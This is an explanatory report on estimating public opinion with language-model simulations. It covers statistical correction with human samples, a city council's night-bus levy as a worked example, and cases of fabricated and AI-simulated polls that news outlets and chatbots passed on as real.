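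The simulations that Cummins compared were far less stable, but he used older models, estimated a harder quantity, and varied the model and the personal details as well as the prompt. Random variation between runs doesn't seem to be the main cause, because his results ranged just as widely among configurations with the temperature set to zero. Averaging over all the configurations gave a correlation of 0.21, close to the human figure of 0.26.

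Estimates for small subgroups need extra care. Rothschild and colleagues warn that results can change when a prompt signals a person's background with a name instead of stating it, or is written in the first person instead of the third.

People and models may also favour an answer because of its position among the options. Morris randomised the order. A user can instead run each question in both orders and average the results, as Bang and colleagues did when they read token probabilities from their small models.

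### Widening the interval for choices that could have gone another way

Suppose the council could defend five configurations equally well. It froze the one that gives 56%, and the others give 50%, 53%, 58% and 63%. The standard deviation of the five estimates is about 5 points.

The council could simply combine this with the RMSE by adding squares: √(6² + 5²) is 7.8, which gives a 95% interval of ±15 points. This counts some of the error twice, because the frozen configuration's past errors already include the effect of having chosen it over the others. If the five estimates typically had a standard deviation of 3 points on past questions, the council can subtract that part:

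√(6² − 3² + 5²) = 7.2.

The interval is then ±14 points, from 42% to 70%, compared with ±12 if the configurations had agreed as well as usual.

The council should list the configurations before seeing any estimates, and include only those that did reasonably well on the benchmark questions. Otherwise someone who wants a narrow interval can pick five nearly identical prompts. The spread can't replace the record of past errors, because an interval based on the spread alone would be ±10 points and would leave out every error the five configurations share.

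### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Different companies' models make overlapping errors, as does one model when its prompt is reworded, so asking several models is a weaker check than it seems. In Bang and colleagues' tests, the errors of similarly strong GPT and Claude models had correlations of 0.68 to 0.81. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging the estimates of two models that each have an RMSE of 6 points lowers the RMSE only to 5.7. All sixteen models combined were worth 25 people's answers, compared with 23 for the best model alone.

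The two strongest models' estimates were much closer to each other than to the truth. When the best model missed a share by more than 5 points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. If two models both estimate support for the levy at 56%, the council has learned little more than it would have from one.

Disagreement is more useful. Zerhoudi tested whether it could pick out estimates that were wrong by more than 10 points. A wrong estimate showed more disagreement than an acceptable one 71% of the time for a country's share, and 87% of the time for the difference between two countries. Disagreement works better for differences because it can't reveal errors common to both countries, and those cancel when one share is subtracted from the other.

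If the fifth of country differences with the most disagreement had been sent to human respondents, 55% of the rest would still have been wrong by more than 10 points where the data were good enough to judge, compared with 64% before that fifth was removed. A council can use disagreement to decide which questions to ask residents first, but agreement doesn't justify leaving a question out.

### When to test again

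An interval based on past errors is valid only while the model and the public stay much as they were. Several events should prompt a new test:

- The provider replaces or updates the model.
- Someone changes the prompt, the settings, the source of the personas or the way of asking for percentages.
- The new question concerns a population, language or subject that the benchmark didn't cover.
- Opinion may have moved since the model's training, because of a scandal, a price rise or just the passing of a year or two.
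- Human results fall outside the intervals too often. One miss means little, but two in a row should happen only about once in 400 times if the intervals are honest and the questions unrelated.

Rerunning a fixed set of questions every month or so can reveal an unannounced update to the model. Suppose two runs of the same version typically differ by 2 points on each question, in random directions. Over 40 questions, the average difference should be within about 0.6 points of zero. If the new answers average 2 points more favourable than last month's, the model has almost certainly changed.

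The rerun can't show whether the new version is better or worse. That requires comparing its estimates with human answers, preferably ones collected after the new version was trained. If an old benchmark has leaked into the training text, the new version will seem to have much smaller errors, and the council will narrow its interval for a night-bus levy whose result the model has never seen.

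## Correcting the model with a sample of real people

A model's past record can't show how far off it is on the night-bus levy itself. To find that out, the council has to ask some residents. It can then subtract the model's error instead of just allowing for it. This is rectification, and it has five steps:

1. Take the profiles of a large random set of residents, say 10,000, and use the model to predict each person's answer.
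2. Pick 400 residents at random and ask them the question.
3. Run the model on the profiles of those same 400 people, with the same prompt and settings.
4. Compare the model's average for the 400 with their real average. The difference is the model's measured error.
5. Subtract that error from the model's average for the 10,000.

In an invented example, 51% of the 400 support the levy, while the model predicts 57% for them and 56% for the 10,000. The model is 6 points too high for the 400, where the council can check it. The corrected estimate for the 10,000 is therefore 56 − 6 = 50%, which is no longer a majority.

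Angelopoulos and colleagues named the general method prediction-powered inference in 2023. The arithmetic is older. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, point out that it matches estimators that survey statisticians have used since at least the 1970s. The usual formula rearranges the steps and adds a weight:

estimate = Y + w(f_N − f_n)

Y is the average human answer, f_n is the model's average for the same people, f_N is its average for the large set, and w is the weight. With w = 1, the estimate is 51 + (56 − 57) = 50%, as before. With w = 0, the council ignores the model and uses the human average of 51%.

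Written this way, the formula starts from the survey and adjusts for chance in who was picked. The model's average is one point higher for the 400 than for residents in general, which suggests that the council happened to pick a slightly pro-bus group. The formula therefore lowers the human figure by one point, or by less if w is below 1.

### Why a poor model doesn't bias the result

The 400 are a random sample of the same population as the 10,000, so f_n averages the same as f_N over all the samples the council might have drawn. The bracket therefore averages zero whatever the model predicts, and the estimate, like Y, averages the true level of support. If a useless model predicted that every resident would vote yes, f_N and f_n would both be 100%, the bracket would be zero, and the estimate would be 51%.

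This holds on average over many samples. *This human study did not involve human subjects* warns that no method can guarantee an unbiased estimate from one particular sample, and that researchers often miss the distinction. A poor model can also make the estimate less precise, because the bracket is rarely exactly zero in practice. If the predictions are unrelated to people's answers, the bracket only adds noise.

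### How many people the model adds

Let σ_Y be the standard deviation of individual answers, σ_f the standard deviation of individual predictions, and r the correlation between the two. If the large set is big enough for f_N to be practically exact, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² + w²σ_f² − 2w r σ_Y σ_f) / n.

With the n humans alone it would be σ_Y²/n. The middle term is noise that comes in with the predictions, and the last term is the human sampling error that they remove. The total is smallest when w = r σ_Y/σ_f, which leaves

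σ_Y²(1 − r²) / n.

A survey of n/(1 − r²) people would have the same variance, so that number is the effective sample size.

For yes/no predictions on a fairly even question, σ_Y and σ_f are about equal, and the variance of the combined estimate is 1 + w² − 2wr times the variance from the humans alone. With r = 0.5 and w = 1, this factor is 1, so the model doesn't make the council's estimate any more precise. With w = 0.5, it is 0.75, so the 400 residents and the model together give an estimate as precise as 533 residents would alone. That estimate is 50.5%.

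| Correlation r | Individual answers predicted correctly | Worth of 400 people at w = 1 | Worth at the best weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 65% | 286 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 400 | 533 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 1,000 | 1,111 |

The second column assumes that residents are evenly split and that the model is equally good at spotting supporters and opponents. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the conversion for other cases. It also shows that when both the predictions and the answers are yes/no, no unbiased method can get a more precise estimate from the same predictions in a large sample.

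The simulated set doesn't have to be enormous. By their formula, when r = 0.5, combining the 400 residents with 10,000 simulated profiles gives an estimate as precise as a survey of 527 residents, and combining them with 1,000 profiles gives one as precise as a survey of 487.

When a survey can correct the model, the accuracy of its average estimate matters less than it does when the model works alone, and its ability to distinguish one resident from another matters more. A model that gives every resident a 51% chance of supporting the levy would match the survey perfectly but add nothing to it. A model that is 20 points too high for everybody could still be very helpful, because the survey can correct that error.

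The council should therefore also keep the model's probabilities instead of drawing a yes or no from them. If the probabilities are accurate and have a correlation of 0.5 with people's answers, answers drawn from them have a correlation of only 0.25, because each draw adds randomness. The 400 residents would then be worth 427 instead of 533. Accurate probabilities also vary less than yes/no answers, which raises the best weight to 1.

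### Choosing the weight

The council doesn't know r in advance, so it has to estimate the best weight from the 400 residents. *PPI++* (2023), which introduced the weight, claims that the resulting estimate is never worse than the one from the humans alone. Mani and colleagues show that this holds only as the human sample becomes large. In a small sample, errors in estimating the weight can reduce precision by more than the model increases it.

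For normally distributed data, the model helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With 400 respondents, that threshold is 0.05, which most models should exceed. With 30 respondents from a single ward, it is 0.19, and many models would fall short.

Using the same people to choose the weight and to calculate the estimate also biases the result a little and tends to make the interval too narrow. The remedy is to split the sample in half, choose the weight on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. Splitting the sample raises the required correlation to about 0.07 for 400 people and 0.28 for 30.

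### What breaks the correction

All of this depends on the bracket averaging zero and on Y being right on average. Several ordinary mistakes can spoil one or the other:

- **The people who answer aren't typical.** If bus users are keener to reply, the 51% is too high, and the corrected estimate will usually be too high as well. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, stress that the method doesn't repair nonresponse. Survey weights belong in both Y and f_n, but they fix only the imbalances that the pollster knows about.
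- **The two sets of profiles differ.** If the survey records car ownership and the population file doesn't, the council has to leave cars out of both. Otherwise f_N and f_n will differ for reasons other than luck.
- **The model changes between runs.** If the provider updates it after the council has processed the 400, and the new version is 4 points more favourable, f_N becomes 60%. With w = 1 the estimate is then 51 + (60 − 57) = 54%, a majority created by a software update.
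- **The model has already seen the answers.** If the council fine-tunes the model on the 400 residents and then measures its error on the same people, the error may appear to be zero. In that case f_n is 51%, and the "corrected" estimate is back at 56%.

An opt-in panel isn't a random sample, so rectifying a model against one can give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

### The gains so far are small

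Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, one mostly about opinions and the other about health. Their large set was a census survey with more than three million profiles. Statistical models trained on earlier survey answers raised the effective sample size by about 7% to 12% when the target was an average. The best language models raised it by less than 3%, so a sample of 400 people would give an estimate about as precise as 411 people would without the model.

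These were fairly weak models, such as GPT-5-mini, and the profiles contained little beyond demographics and work. A pollster who weights a sample by age and education probably already has some of the benefit, because weighting uses the same knowledge of the population.

The language models did better on questions with no past answers to train on. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with people's answers, about as well as those of a statistical model trained on 1,000 people. But health is unusually easy to predict from age and income, and answers to a question about night buses may be harder to predict.

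Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) brought the method to social science experiments in *The Mixed Subjects Design*. Their design treats human answers as the standard and the model's predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative. It includes a calculation for dividing a budget between people and cheaper predictions. When Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, the effective sample size rose to at most 11,275, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.35 between the predictions and the human decisions. The correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues measured for digital twins would raise the effective sample size of 400 people only to 417.

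Sometimes adding the model's estimates to the human sample doesn't help. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, the best weight for the model's estimates was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one dataset and for 40 of 133 in another.

### Correcting the model or training it

Human answers can be used to fine-tune a model as well as to correct its estimates, and a council with a limited number of answers has to choose how to use them. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, compared the two uses on three American survey questions about what people had eaten the day before, whether they lived better than their parents had, and whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They generated answers in four ways, two with personas and two with fine-tuned models.

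Without correction, the estimates were off by an average of 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on the method. Correcting them with 100 human answers and a well-chosen weight on the model's estimates cut the average error to between 3% and 5%. Most of this improvement came from the human answers. The average weights were only about 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions, so the corrected estimates were mostly the human averages with a small adjustment.

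The gain in effective sample size is a better measure of what the model contributed. It averaged between 1% and 7%, with a high of 14% on the diet question. With the weight fixed at 1, every method made the estimate less precise, and the 100 people gave an average effective sample size of between 57 and 68.

Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 human answers to the diet survey between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction, and they recommend using most of the answers for correction. Using 600 or more for fine-tuning increased the effective sample size more, but the gain averaged only 1.2%.

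That gain applies only to the interviews left for correction. If a council used 800 of its 1,000 interviews for fine-tuning, it would have 200 left, which the model's help would make as informative as perhaps 202, instead of the full 1,000. For a single question, there is no good reason to use new interviews for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the council can use answers from old surveys, or when it wants a better model for later questions.

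A correction for the whole population can also make the estimates for some groups worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one to everybody in the diet survey, the error shrank for six of the seven groups they checked but grew from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Correcting each group separately avoids this but requires enough respondents in each group.

### Correcting the results of an experiment

To test a leaflet, the council can correct the average in each arm and subtract one from the other. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) derive a family of estimators for this in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* and show that these are unbiased for the average effect even in small samples.

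One of them, difference-in-predictions, has the model predict each simulated person's answer both with and without the leaflet. Subtracting one answer from the other removes much of the variation between people, so the council needs fewer simulated people. Other versions use a separate weight for each arm, in case the model predicts one better than the other.

*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), a software guide, gives an example in which a researcher has $5,000, a human answer costs $5 and a model's prediction costs one cent. Spending the whole budget on human answers buys 1,000 of them and gives a standard error of 0.0595. The best mix, 970 people and 7,500 simulated people, lowers the standard error to 0.0431. Matching that with human answers alone would take about 1,900 people.

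This is far better than anything in the real tests above because the example uses made-up data, in which the predictions have correlations of about 0.77 and 0.64 with the answers. At a correlation of 0.3, the same budget would give the precision of somewhat under 1,100 people. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) reports matching the usual precision with up to 20% fewer people in real studies cut down to 75 participants each.

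A model that ranks leaflets very well may still be of little use for rectification, which depends on the correlation between individual people's answers and the model's predictions within each arm. The correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues reported doesn't measure this, because it compares predicted and real effects across many experiments. A model that correctly predicts a 4-point gain but gives every resident in an arm the same probability of saying yes would add nothing to the council's experiment.

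### Adding the model as a few extra people

Bang and colleagues instead take a weighted average of the survey result and the model's estimate. If the model has been as accurate in the past as a survey of 23 people, they count its estimate as 23 extra respondents. For the levy, this gives (400 × 51 + 23 × 56)/423, or 51.3%.

Pooling adds the equivalent of a fixed number of people to a survey, so it matters most when the survey is small. With 100 residents, pooling gives the precision of a survey of 123, while rectification at r = 0.3 gives the precision of 110. With 400 residents, pooling gives 423 and rectification gives 440. The two methods are equally precise at about 230 residents.

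However, pooling gives up the guarantee against bias, because it relies on the model's record on other questions and the model might be far off on the levy. An error of 31 points, like the one in Morris's zoning question, would shift a pooled estimate from 100 people by nearly 6 points.

Bang and colleagues found that human data improved estimates much more for subgroups. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for particular groups of Americans were about as accurate as asking 27 members of the group. When the prompt also included the real result for the whole population, they were as accurate as asking 163. Using that overall result as the estimate for every group was only as accurate as asking 15. A good overall poll can therefore make a model useful for estimating group differences when its estimates would otherwise be doubtful.

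Most of the improvement comes from simple arithmetic. If the model estimates 66% support among residents under 40 and 56% overall, and the survey finds 51% overall, the council can add the model's 10-point gap to the survey result and estimate 61% support among residents under 40. Errors that affect both of the model's estimates equally cancel out, and this step alone made Claude Fable 5.2's estimates worth as much as a sample of 116 people. That result is based on questions from one pollster's weekly American surveys, and the method does not correct the model's gap if it is wrong for the council's own city.

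### The model or more interviews

If an interview costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent, the model's savings don't cover the work of setting it up. With 400 residents and r = 0.3, the model adds the equivalent of 40 people, who would cost $200 to interview. The 10,000 predictions cost $100, which leaves a saving of $100, less than the cost of paying someone for the afternoon that setup takes.

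A model is more likely to be worth using when the survey is expensive. The extra people it effectively adds to the sample are worth r²/(1 − r²) times the cost of the interviews. If preparing the profiles and checking the results takes $2,000 of staff time, a model with r = 0.3 pays for itself only when the interviews cost more than about $21,000. With r = 0.5, the threshold is about $6,300. Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000, so a model with r = 0.3 would roughly break even.

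The council may save more by moving interviews between questions. If all the questions matter equally and cost the same to ask, the best way to divide a fixed number of interviews is in proportion to the square root of each question's variance after correction. For example, if people are evenly split on two questions, and the model's answers have a correlation of 0.8 with theirs on the first and zero on the second, the remaining variances are in the ratio 0.36 to 1. Their square roots are in the ratio 0.6 to 1, so out of 800 interviews, 300 should go to the first question and 500 to the second.

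In *Rectification Difficulty*, correction alone reduced the mean squared error by 3.6% in one dataset and 1.5% in the other. Reallocating the interviews as well increased the reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%, equivalent to needing about a tenth fewer people. The researchers used past surveys to predict which questions would be hard for the model, so they needed no pilot. Leaving questions out of the survey altogether is riskier. Bang and colleagues found that asking 50 people every question and pooling their answers with Claude Fable 5.2's worked better overall than asking 100 people half the questions and using the model for the rest.

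### When the human sample is enough

Many decisions don't need the correction. If 60% of the 400 residents had supported the levy, the 95% interval would run from 55% to 65%, and a narrower one wouldn't change what the council does.

To keep its risk of losing the ballot to 5%, the council needs an estimate of about 60% if it uses the model alone. Surveying 400 residents without a model lowers that threshold to 54.1%, and adding a model at r = 0.5 lowers it further to 53.6%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from asking people.

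At 51%, adding the model's predictions doesn't settle the decision either. The chance that there is no majority is about 34% from the residents alone and 41% after correction with w = 0.5, compared with the 16% that the model's estimate of 56% seemed to imply. Telling 51% apart from 50% with the usual 95% margin takes about 9,600 people. To reach the same precision with 400 interviews, the council would need predictions that have a correlation of 0.98 with residents' answers, which is closer than people agree with their own earlier answers.

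If the main worry is that the people who replied differ from those who didn't, any extra money should go to reminders and home visits, because simulating a thousand more residents won't show what the people who ignored the survey think about buses.

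## Judging claims about public opinion that come from AI

The council knows where each of its figures came from, but a resident who reads "56% of residents support a night-bus levy" in a news story or a chatbot's answer usually doesn't. The figure could come from a real poll that the chatbot found online or from a simulation whose makers describe it as one, or somebody could have made it up. These look identical in a headline but need different checks. For a real poll, the reader needs to find the original release. For a simulation, they need to check its record of past errors, and for an invented figure, whether the pollster ever interviewed anyone.

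### Polls that chatbots pass on

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). During the 2026 midterm campaign, the organisation Innovating for the Public Good put common voter questions about 63 competitive races to seven AI and search services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. It had collected 151,872 answers by 20 October, when a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted inventing nearly all of its data.

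Innovating for the Public Good's *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (2026) reports that 869 of the answers quoted a Wedgewood poll, in 15 of the 63 races. That is 0.6% of the answers, but the rate was presumably higher among answers about polls, because the questions also covered voting and candidates.

The services found Wedgewood's figures on aggregators, sites that collect polls into tables and averages, and none of the answers cited Wedgewood's own website. The most common aggregators were 270toWin, cited in 481 answers, and Pollsmax, cited in 465. Answers that cited any of the eight main aggregators cited an average of 2.3, so one invented poll could look as if several sources had confirmed it. Wedgewood's figures appeared in 122 answers about Georgia's races. Of these, 34 called the poll the most recent and 23 gave its sample size. None of those that the organisation reviewed questioned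 the pollster.

Major newspapers were using the same figures, and a careful person with a search engine would probably have repeated them too. A better test of the chatbots would be how quickly their answers changed after the admission, but the Wedgewood analysis stops on that day. Copilot repeated the figures 298 times and Gemini only 13, but Gemini may quote fewer polls of any kind, so the difference doesn't show that it vets them better.

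Fake polls were one of several problems. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports that accuracy varied a lot between AI services and that answers in English and Spanish differed significantly. Rothschild and colleagues warn that AI summaries of survey findings can leave out the uncertainty and the method.

Someone who gets a poll result from a chatbot should ask for the pollster's name and the interview dates, read the pollster's own release, and search for news of a retraction. If the chatbot can't name a pollster, the figure may be the model's guess.

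### Polls that nobody conducted

Median Strategies appeared in August 2026 and published polls of the races for mayor of Los Angeles and for governor of Wisconsin and Nevada. One poll showed Mayor Karen Bass leading by about 12 points. Bass shared it as a sign of momentum, and the California Post reported it. Median then admitted to the Los Angeles Times that it had invented the results. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the price of a bet on Bass had risen from about 63 to 65 cents on the prediction market Kalshi. In Wisconsin, Median had shown Francesca Hong 23 points ahead in the Democratic primary, which she lost by half a point.

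The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls, never used Median's figures. They noticed that the releases didn't say who ran the firm, and when they asked, they got no reply. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, told Peoples and colleagues that a fake pollster that gave plausible answers could have fooled her.

The fake pollster Wedgewood started publishing polls in June. When FiftyPlusOne asked about its background, Wedgewood gave two names and confirmed its methods, and FiftyPlusOne established that one of the two people had worked in polling. Wedgewood also answered questions from the New York Times about its samples, weighting and funding. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that the Times went on to cite about 15 of its polls.

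In October, Wedgewood sent FiftyPlusOne the individual answers behind its polls. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton investigated the data, concluded that it was fraudulent and asked Wedgewood for comment (*FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, 2026). Wedgewood publicly confessed, but maintains that one poll, in Nebraska, was real.

Both firms called their work an experiment. Pollster Roth Smith (2026) doubts this in the opinion piece *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media* and mentions a suspicion that the firms wanted to profit from prediction markets. Median's creator denies having traded on those markets.

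Whatever the motive, the figures may have done damage. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, dropped out of a Democratic primary after a Wedgewood poll in June put her in single digits. Greenwood (2026) reports in *'It's Misinformation'* that she told her followers her fundraising had then "dried up" and reporters had started calling about her leaving the race. We can't know how her campaign would have gone without the poll.

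AI is known to have played only a small part in these cases. Median's creator, a 21-year-old graduate, said he used AI to build the website, according to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*. It isn't established that a model produced either firm's figures, and people can make up polls without one. In 2010, the political blog Daily Kos said that a firm had supplied it with fraudulent polls. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Neal Rothschild, 2026) presents Median as part of an "AI-enabled" flood of false content, which goes further than the evidence about Median's figures.

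The next case could be harder to catch. Morris says AI tools now make it trivial to fabricate a pollster's paperwork and result tables. FiftyPlusOne caught Wedgewood by examining its raw data, but a model answering as a thousand personas can also produce raw data, and these forgeries will get better as synthetic responses become more realistic. Checks that involve an outside company are harder to cheat, because a vendor can confirm or deny that it did the work. Radcliffe, for example, asked Median where its list of voters came from and which vendor had carried out part of the survey.

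### Simulations that news outlets report as polls

Synthetic responses can be an honest forecast, but they become a fake poll if the publisher calls them a poll. In March 2026, Axios reported that 88% of Americans considered maternal mortality a serious problem, and that only 43.6% understood that the American rate was higher than in similar countries. No American had answered either question. An organisation called Heartland Forward had commissioned the figures from Aaru, a company that simulates people with AI agents.

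FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) shows how this happened. The release explained at the bottom that the respondents were simulated, but the Axios story read like any other report on a poll. Axios later added an editor's note calling Aaru "an AI simulation research firm", as Tangermann reports in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*

Weatherby and Recht, in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, call the findings "made up". That is a little unfair to Aaru, because a simulation follows a procedure that someone could test against real answers, while Median had no procedure. But a reader of the original story couldn't have known the difference and would have believed that Americans had said these things.

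AI estimates also look more precise than they are. In 2024, Semafor reported that Aaru's simulated polls usually drew on about 5,000 agents. The usual formula gives a margin of error of ±1.4 points for 5,000 responses, but that margin leaves out the model's own error. Reporting a result as 43.6% rather than "somewhat under half" also overstates its precision.

FiftyPlusOne banned simulated polls from its averages, including any that mix real and simulated respondents. Averaging works partly because different pollsters make different mistakes, but simulations share many of their mistakes with each other. FiftyPlusOne also argues that its statistical models couldn't determine how much information a simulated poll contains.

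An aggregator could partly solve that second problem by counting a simulation as a very small poll, much as Bang and colleagues count Claude Fable 5.2's estimate as 23 extra respondents. But then the simulation would hardly affect the average, and a second one from a similar model would add even less. FiftyPlusOne therefore loses very little accuracy by banning simulations, and its staff don't have to vet each one.

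### What the pollsters' code requires

In June 2026, members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended their ethics code to cover cases like this. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines respondents as human beings, which excludes synthetic responses and digital twins. Researchers who include either in a study of public opinion must identify them as AI-created. Researchers should not use the words "poll" and "survey" for data created by AI, because those words imply that the data come primarily from people. Under these rules, Heartland Forward could still publish Aaru's figures but should not call them a poll.

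When researchers release results, they must disclose:

- whether they selected the sample at random, recruited volunteers, generated the sample with AI or combined these, and, in a combined sample, that not all participants were human;
- how they generated any AI responses;
- the number of human responses from each source;
- which tasks AI performed, such as generating answers, interviewing people or cleaning data;
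- where and how people checked the AI's output;
- the limitations of the research, including those of any AI tools.

They must also disclose the sponsor, the exact questions, the dates and the weighting, as they would for any poll. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* gives the full list.

If the council publishes its corrected estimate, which combines 400 residents' answers with predictions for 10,000 profiles, it can describe the result as a survey of 400 people adjusted with a model, but not as a survey of 10,000. A sample of 600 real and 400 simulated residents is harder to label. The data come primarily from people, so a publisher could argue that "poll" is allowed as long as it discloses the mixture. FiftyPlusOne's rule is stricter but easier to apply.

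AAPOR's Code requires researchers to be open but doesn't require their results to be accurate, and they can comply even by stating that information about the AI's validation is unavailable. The Code gives no formula for a simulation's margin of error, although it forbids claiming more precision than the methods justify. AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow the Code, but it doesn't certify anyone's competence, and a news outlet can ignore the Code. Usefully, the Code also requires researchers to try to correct clients and partners who misrepresent their results, which would cover a sponsor that promotes a simulation as a poll.

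The Code also offers little protection against liars. Wedgewood gave convincing answers to many of the questions a careful aggregator would ask. AAPOR expects its members to share their datasets on request, which might have exposed Wedgewood sooner, but researchers can withhold the data for up to a year.

### What an accurate simulation would still lack

Even if simulations became as accurate as good polls, they would not involve asking real people, which Courtney Kennedy of Pew Research Center argues is central to the purpose of polling. She accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers. Polls let leaders hear about people's hardships and what they want the government to do. FiftyPlusOne makes a similar argument, citing the political scientist Sidney Verba's view that polls give everyone an equal chance to take part in democracy.

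But hardly anyone takes part in any given poll. Kennedy herself says that each person's chance of being selected for Pew's panel is tiny. The argument is stronger if we compare a poll to a jury instead of an election. Most people never serve on a jury, but drawing names by lot stops officials from choosing whose judgement counts. In a simulation, whoever writes the personas and picks the model has much more control over whose views appear and how they are presented.

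Real respondents can also refuse to answer, change their minds or say something nobody expected. AAPOR's Code protects their right to skip any question, while a simulation may supply an answer for people who would have refused. Simulated voters can change their minds too. Semafor reported that after a gunman shot Donald Trump in 2024, many of Aaru's agents switched to supporting him, and many switched back within hours. Real voters may have done the same, but pollsters would have had to ask them to find out.

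A Florida case shows what can go wrong when an analyst trusts a profile over a person's own answer. In 2026, the Public Sentiment Institute polled the primary for governor and found Jay Collins with support in the twenties. The firm thought this was too high, so it took Collins supporters whose profiles looked more like those of another candidate's voters and shifted them towards James Fishback, whose campaign had paid the firm $1,575 in June. FiftyPlusOne permanently banned the firm after it admitted this. Collins finished in the mid-twenties and Fishback got 10%, according to Morris.

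The firm assumed that people with a certain profile ought to support a certain candidate. Its admission doesn't mention AI, but simulating voters with AI personas relies on the same assumption. The firm could discover its mistake because it had the respondents' real answers, while someone who has only simulated answers has nothing to compare them with until the votes are counted.

Simulations can also misrepresent groups even when the overall total is accurate. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued in 2025 that language models tend to portray demographic groups inaccurately and understate the differences within them. Writers seldom state their identity, so a model asked to answer as a blind person may rely on what sighted people have written about blindness. Training also rewards models for giving likely answers rather than the full range of answers a group would give.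 In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), the campaign writer Allen Porter adds that two voters with nearly identical profiles can interpret the same message in completely different ways.

Much of this objection is about accuracy. A model that reproduced every group's full range of answers wouldn't make any group seem more uniform than it is. But its users would still be relying on a company's software in place of people who could have spoken for themselves, and this matters most for groups that others have often spoken for.

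The last objection concerns the effects of publication. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns that AI can make it hard to distinguish measuring opinion from manufacturing it. Poll figures influence donors, reporters and gamblers, as McMorrow's campaign and the bets on Bass suggest. Real polls have the same influence, so influence alone isn't a reason to reject simulations. The new risk is that a model's error could move opinion, and later models could then learn from the published figures. FiftyPlusOne fears that polls and synthetic data will feed each other until actual opinion gets lost.

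Such a loop would be more dangerous when fewer of the published figures came from real polls. Suppose a model estimates support by averaging all the published figures and then adds 4 points of its own bias. If half of the figures are accurate polls and half are the model's previous estimates, each new estimate inherits half of the previous error and adds 4 points, so the error settles at 8 points. If only a tenth of the figures are accurate polls, it settles at 40. Real models don't work this simply, and developers can remove labelled simulations from their training data, but they can't easily remove simulations published as polls.

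### The case for publishing them anyway

Defenders of simulations can reply that asking people doesn't guarantee accuracy. Murphy reported in *Urban Milwaukee* that Wedgewood's poll of the Wisconsin primary was closer to the result than polls by Marquette and State Navigate. Wedgewood has since disowned all its polls except the one in Nebraska, so its Wisconsin poll was apparently invented, unlike the other two.

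This is embarrassing for pollsters, but it is only weak evidence for simulations. One close result can be luck, and it can't show that a firm interviewed anybody. A forecaster who doesn't claim to have interviewed people can fairly ask to be judged on accuracy alone, but that requires a record over many questions.

Surveys are expensive and most local decisions never get one, so a simulation often wouldn't replace a poll. Harvard's Ash Center imagines politicians asking a chatbot what people think and getting a detailed answer immediately, though it concedes that this could worsen concerns about quality. If a parish council is deciding where to put a bench, the alternative to a simulation is probably a councillor's hunch. Even a model only as informative as a survey of 20 people might improve on that.

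The same reply is weaker for groups that pollsters seldom reach. A simulation may be the only estimate of what recent immigrants think about a clinic's opening hours, but there will be little human data to check it against. Once the clinic has a figure, its managers may also feel less pressure to ask the immigrants themselves.

Defenders' further claim that a labelled forecast deceives nobody holds only for people who read the label. Aaru's explanation was lost in the first retelling, and in Georgia most of the chatbot answers that quoted Wedgewood left out even the sample size. The label therefore has to be part of the claim itself. It is harder to drop the label from "A model predicts that 56% of residents would support the levy" than from "56% of residents support the levy" with a note at the bottom of the page.

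Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) take a position between these camps in their *Nature* essay, *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research*. According to a summary in Fabio Giglietto's online research notes, they see a real risk that synthetic respondents will replace people, and they regard generative AI as an unusually rapid change that affects every stage of a survey. But they argue for a measured response rather than alarm, because survey research has adapted to new technology many times.

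The history is reassuring about interviewing and data processing, but less so about synthetic respondents, because the telephone and the internet gave pollsters new ways to reach people, while a simulation produces answers without asking anyone. Five of the essay's nine authors also served on the AAPOR task force, so the essay and the task force's report are not independent judgements. In the report, Rothschild and colleagues predict that AI will reshape survey research but not replace it.

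### Questions to ask about a published figure

After the Median case, AAPOR (2026) advised journalists to ask how a poll was done, especially when the result is new or unexpected. Readers can do the same with any figure about what people want:

1. How many people answered? If the publisher doesn't say, the number may be zero.
2. Who did the work, who paid for it, and can anyone outside the firm confirm that it took place? Wedgewood had a methodology statement and answered its emails.
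3. Where did the figure first appear? Trace it back to the original release, count repeated reports of one poll as one poll, and check whether the publisher has withdrawn it.
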